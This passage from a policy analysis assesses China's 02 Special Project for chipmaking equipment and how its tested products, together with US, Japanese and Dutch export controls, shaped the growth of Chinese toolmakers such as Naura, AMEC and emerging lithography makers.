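VerWey's second paper is a broad attack on Chinese chip policy. It argues that officials spread money across overlapping funds and badly run state companies, and that China lacked the skilled engineers to absorb foreign technology. VerWey expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up with one generation only to find that the leaders had moved on. SMIC was five to six years behind, with about a tenth of TSMC's capacity. (A table in the same paper has China only "1 to 2" years behind in 2018, but this probably means generations.)

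Much of this criticism is not really about the 02 Special Project. The overlapping funds that VerWey describes mostly bought stakes in companies, which the programme did not do. AMEC, perhaps the programme's strongest toolmaker, was founded by the kind of experienced engineers VerWey thought China lacked. But VerWey also criticised China's dependence on imported tools. The programme's defenders have no good answer to that criticism, which Ye's own 13% figure supports.

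Fu and Quan, who work at a science policy institute in Shanghai, were more concerned about the toolmakers, which they said had low market share and were slow to move from development to sales. In 2015, seven years into the programme, the ten Chinese companies in their table sold about 2 billion yuan (roughly $320 million) of equipment, while Applied Materials alone sold $6.4 billion.

陈 reports average sales growth of 18.9% a year at 35 Chinese toolmakers from 2014 to 2016, and about 30% in 2017, which was less than the world market's growth of about 40% that year. A defender of the programme could still point out that sales were growing and that tools take many years to develop.

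Fu and Quan also thought the industry relied too much on the national major project. AMEC's heavy use of grants partly supports this view. However, few private investors would have paid for a first machine that no factory wanted to test, and Fu and Quan also recommended more state research funding.

Two of their other criticisms are weaker. They claim that the industry was out of touch with the market, but the paper they cite is from 2006, before the programme began. They also found gaps in state support for lithography lenses and lasers, but the programme had teams working on both, and those teams needed more time and perhaps more money.

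Ye himself listed several problems in the January 2019 talk. Tools and materials were still a weak point, and China did not have enough varieties of process even at 28 nm and older nodes. Local governments were backing too many similar projects. Companies were struggling to afford the research they needed now that they were competing directly with foreign rivals, and China had done too little basic research to support bigger advances.

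The programme was only partly to blame for rival factories, rising research costs and the shortage of basic research. It could not stop cities from building rival factories, although its demand for local matching funds gave them a reason to favour their own companies. Rising research costs were partly a sign of progress, because companies now had products to sell and competitors to keep up with. The shortage of basic research is harder to excuse, but it was a likely result of asking for finished products within three or four years.

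Ye was also arguing for continued state funding, and admitting that the work was unfinished helped that case. Even so, the 2019 article's assessment seems fair. A small part of the industry had made breakthroughs, most of it was still working towards them, and some had barely started.

No official final evaluation of the programme appears to be public. Officials presumably have the material for one, because every project had to go through an audit and an acceptance review. The files from those reviews should show when each tool passed its trial and how many the maker had sold by then. Even a list of those dates and sales for the 37 projects in the 2011 call would be more useful than any coverage rate officials have published.

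## How much did the programme help China respond to export controls on tools?

The 02 Special Project ended in 2020, just as the United States began to cut Chinese chipmakers off from foreign tools. Chinese toolmakers' sales then grew several times over. The programme helped because it had already put many of their products through factory trials, but the controls gave factories a much stronger reason to buy those products. The programme produced almost no lithography tools that factories could order.

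### The controls

For most of the programme's life, Chinese factories could buy nearly any tool they could afford. The main exception was the extreme ultraviolet scanner, which the Dutch government has never licensed for sale to China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands then restricted other tools in stages:

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | US | Puts SMIC on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods |
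| October 2022 | US | Requires licences for tools that make logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, or advanced memory; limits what US staff may do for such factories |
| December 2022 | US | Puts SMEE and Yangtze Memory on the Entity List |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 kinds of tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's newer immersion scanners |
| October 2023 | US | Extends its rules to more tools, including some older immersion scanners |
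| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for two older immersion models |
| December 2024 | US | Adds 24 types of tool; puts about 140 organisations on the Entity List, including Naura, Piotech, ACM's Shanghai company and SiCarrier |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Requires licences for more measuring and inspection tools |
| September 2025 | US | Extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones; suspends this in November for a year |

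Being on the Entity List makes it hard for a chipmaker to buy foreign machines and for a toolmaker to buy US parts for the machines it builds. Ye and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the main Chinese toolmakers were all on the list, but the December 2024 additions did not include AMEC.

A US bill introduced in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would go further by covering sales of all immersion scanners to China and repairs to machines already there, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules before the US could act alone. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, when the Dutch prime minister called it "extremely unwise", as People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported. A US rule issued in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry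 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly concerns chips and overseas data centres.

### What the programme had left in place

Ye and colleagues report that the national major projects fostered more than 200 companies in chipmaking, packaging, tools, materials and parts, and that nearly 60 of them have listed their shares. "Fostered" overstates the programme's role in companies like AMEC, which had a product before the programme began.

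Having tested products helped China more than having many equipment companies. By 2020 Chinese companies were selling etchers, deposition tools, furnaces, cleaning tools and polishers that had already run in at least one factory. Naura usually takes five to seven years to develop an advanced tool. At that pace, a company starting from nothing in October 2022 would have finished its first machine between late 2027 and late 2029.

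The trials had also made toolmakers and factories work together. Their engineers knew which parts failed and whom to call, and a factory that had tried one of Naura's furnaces could judge the next one faster. The chip industry now employs more than 500,000 people, about 100,000 of them in core research teams, but Ye and colleagues do not estimate how many the programme trained.

### Why factories began to buy

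Before the export controls, the lower price of a Chinese tool often didn't make up for the risk of failure, even if the tool had been tested. Suppose a foreign etcher costs $4 million and a Chinese one $2.8 million. The factory's manager thinks the Chinese machine adds a 10% risk of a failure that would cost $20 million in ruined wafers and delays. The expected loss of $2 million exceeds the $1.2 million saving, so the manager buys the foreign machine.

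Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the foreign supplier loses its licence and stops servicing its machine, again at a cost of $20 million. The two risks cancel out, and the Chinese etcher is the better buy. But if nobody has tested the Chinese machine and its extra risk of failure is 50%, the manager should still buy the foreign one. Controls on this scale help a local toolmaker only if its product is already fairly good.

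After the October 2022 export controls, US toolmakers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, which depended on them to maintain its machines.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese equipment when adding capacity, though the government had not published the rule. Some recent orders for Chinese tools may therefore reflect official pressure more than chipmakers' own preferences.

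### How fast the toolmakers grew

Chinese toolmakers sold about 85.3 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion) of equipment in 2024, according to Ye and colleagues, up from 1.7 billion in 2008. That is growth of about 28% a year for 16 years. They give no total for 2020, which would be needed to compare growth before and after the controls. The annual accounts of Naura and AMEC are a partial substitute:

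| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura's revenue (billion yuan) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 14.7 | 29.8 |
| Average annual growth since the previous column | | 35% | 56% | 43% |
| AMEC's revenue (billion yuan) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Average annual growth since the previous column | | 18% | 44% | 38% |

Both companies grew faster after 2020, but they grew fastest between 2020 and 2022, mostly before the broad US rules of October 2022. Factories may already have been reacting to the listing of SMIC, or to the US action that began in 2019 against the telecoms company Huawei. A worldwide chip shortage also led factories everywhere to order more machines.

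Foreign and Chinese suppliers together sold $18.72 billion of chipmaking equipment in China in 2020, according to figures from the industry association SEMI in Printed Electronics Now (2021). SEMI's figure for 2024 was about $50 billion. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore have more than doubled its sales without gaining market share. Naura's revenue grew nearly fivefold and AMEC's fourfold, so both gained share, but the larger market accounts for much of their growth.

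The newest estimate of the localisation rate comes from the Chinese research firm JiWei. 이 (2026) reported in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* that Chinese machines made up about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new tools in a year and 35% of installed tools. Both figures are well above the 13% that Ye gave for new production lines in 2019.

Naura rose from eighth among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, in a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net. AMEC was 13th and SMEE 20th, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Ye and colleagues, using another firm's data, also show Naura rising, but they have it entering the top ten only in 2023 and reaching sixth in 2024.

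Chinese toolmakers continued to grow in 2026. Nine of ten listed companies increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of the year, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Naura's revenue grew by 25%, but research costs and lower margins held down its profit (Li, 2026, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*).

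### The programme, the controls or the money?

The best argument for the programme is that factories had reason to worry about the supply of all types of chipmaking tools, but Chinese companies sold the types they had already developed and tested, mostly during the programme. In 2025, Chinese companies had 12.6% of the world market for polishing tools, 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools and 9.8% for deposition tools, but only 0.2% for lithography tools, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026).

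The comparison between scanners and polishers is imperfect because scanners are harder to make, and because the controls still allowed Chinese factories to buy many of ASML's immersion machines for several years, which reduced their need for a Chinese one. The programme also funded lithography, so the gap between the two doesn't show that its funding was enough to produce a tool.

Ion implanters support the opposite case. A Chinese implanter had passed its factory trial by early 2018, yet Chinese makers lost world market share over the five years to 2024. In 2025 they gained 2.8 percentage points, their largest gain in any kind of tool that Dohmen and Feldgoise tracked. The product had existed for years, so something else must have changed, and the tighter controls of December 2024 are an obvious candidate. Chinese chemical vapour deposition tools had also won few orders, even after one passed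 its trial.

Investors and local governments also deserve credit. AMEC and Anji were among the first companies to list on the STAR Market, which Shanghai's stock exchange opened for technology companies in 2019. In 2021 AMEC raised 8.2 billion yuan in a single share sale, about 20 times the grants it had counted in profit from 2016 to 2018. Naura raised 8.5 billion yuan the same year. The Big Fund bought stakes in toolmakers and in the factories that were their customers, while cities subsidised new factories. The funding for factories increased demand for every supplier's tools, including foreign ones.

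Stockpiling had mixed effects on demand for Chinese tools. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, as factories bought scanners while they still could. The company expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The stockpiling reduced demand for a Chinese scanner, but it probably increased demand for Chinese etchers and deposition tools, because factories need these to use alongside the scanners.

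Some recent demand has little to do with either the programme or the controls. 이 also cites a worldwide shortage of tools, and *China's chip equipment sector faces earnings scrutiny amid soaring stock prices* (Liu, 2026) links investors' enthusiasm to a boom in memory chips.

The controls probably explain more of the market share that Chinese toolmakers have gained since 2020 than the programme does. In its 12 years, the programme did not persuade factories to buy Chinese tools on a large scale. But without the products it helped develop, the controls would have left factories short of machines for several years, and Chinese toolmakers would have had much less to sell them.

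### Lithography since 2020

SMEE missed the 2021 date that Chinese newspapers had forecast for delivery of its first 28 nm immersion scanner. In December 2025 the science ministry bought a scanner from SMEE for about 110 million yuan ($16 million). An ASML immersion scanner costs several times as much, so this was probably a simpler dry machine, though the ministry may have paid a special price. A sale to a ministry is weaker evidence that a scanner is ready for production than an order from a chip factory.

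China's 0.2% share of the lithography market is worth well under $100 million a year, which seems too little to put SMEE in the world top 20. Much of SMEE's revenue presumably comes from packaging machines and other equipment.

Other companies have now overtaken it, at least in public. Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion scanners in 2026, and factories have begun testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reported that SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Five machines do not yet refute that forecast. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026)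 reports that Chinese makers are aiming for about five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

Yuliangsheng, also in Shanghai, helped develop another immersion scanner, or possibly the same one. The company is a spin-off from SiCarrier, a toolmaker that the Shenzhen city government set up in 2021 and that showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in 2025. SMIC is testing the scanner and Huawei is testing it on its own lines, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Financial Times has reported close ties between SiCarrier and Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation.

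The leading Chinese scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have been taken from ASML machines. The use of Zeiss lenses suggests that the Changchun optics institute's work for the programme had not produced lenses good enough for production, or had not produced enough of them.

Huawei is also investing in lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into factories. The programme's office had tried something similar by putting toolmakers and chipmakers in the same consortia, although Stanciuc describes Huawei's coordinating role as new. Huawei has an advantage over the office because it needs the chips and can test the machines itself.

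China's extreme ultraviolet work is further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light, and that the Changchun institute had helped get its optics working. The institute had led the programme's extreme ultraviolet project, so this is probably the programme's clearest legacy in advanced lithography. The prototype had made no chips by August 2026, according to James. One analyst put the work at a stage similar to ASML's in 2004, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. ASML then took about 15 years to get its machines into volume production, though a follower may be faster.

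To make AI chips, Chinese factories must form 7 nm patterns by exposing the same layer several times with immersion scanners, which is slower and gives more chances for error. For now, they depend mainly on the ASML machines they already own.

### Inspection, parts and photoresist

Inspection tools were another weak point. They must find defects much smaller than the wavelength of visible light while wafers move past quickly, and their makers learn from the most advanced factories what to look for. The US company KLA, which specialises in these tools, had 6.8% of China's entire equipment market in an undated estimate by Ye and colleagues. The programme's office seems to have expected the tools to be difficult to develop, since in 2011 it asked for a smaller contribution from companies developing some of them.

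A Chinese tool can also contain many foreign parts, including pumps, seals, gas-flow meters and the power supplies that create plasma. Ye and colleagues write that Chinese parts makers still struggle to meet toolmakers' standards for precision and reliability. The 2011 call included projects on components, but a toolmaker working towards a trial in two or three years had good reason to buy the best foreign parts. Naura and Piotech lost access to many US parts in December 2024.

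Photoresist is a similar problem for the new scanners. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion machines use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

### The programmes that followed

No single public programme replaced the 02 Special Project. Ye and colleagues mention a national effort on "key core technologies", but the government has published much less about it than the 02 office did in its calls for projects. In March 2026 the head of China's planning agency publicly promised hundreds of billions of yuan, possibly up to a trillion, for chips, commercial satellites and computing power, according to Caixin's *China’s Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026). The pledge covers three industries, so it cannot be compared with the cost of the 02 programme.

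The state still supports research and factory trials, but investment funds and large companies such as Huawei have become more important. With so much money available, duplication has also grown. Ye and colleagues count more than five Chinese companies in almost every type of tool that China can already make. They blame US limits on advanced chips, which pushed companies into simpler products, as well as local governments and investors hoping to profit from a stock market listing. They write that some companies use their position in the supply chain to take resources and copy products that other Chinese companies already make well. They don't name these companies, but the description could fit SiCarrier.

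By November 2026 an industry association official counted about ten companies developing lithography machines, and other types of tool often had more than ten or even 20 companies, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*. Mergers have begun, with Naura taking control of Kingsemi, which makes coaters and developers, and AMEC buying a controlling stake in a polishing-tool maker that competes with Hwatsing.

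Ye and colleagues want the next programmes to stop treating catching up and import substitution as the main goal. They would keep the trials that brought toolmakers and factories together, but tie research grants more closely to state investment, steer local governments towards different specialities and make mergers easier. They would also back technologies that depend less on the tools China cannot buy. Their main example is a transistor built on a thin layer of silicon over an insulator, which they say needs scanners one or two generations less advanced and 20% fewer types of tool than the usual design.

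This would build on the strengths China gained from the programme. But foreign chipmakers mostly use the technology at about 18–28 nm, for products such as car electronics and connected devices, so it would not soon replace the chips that the controls were meant to block.
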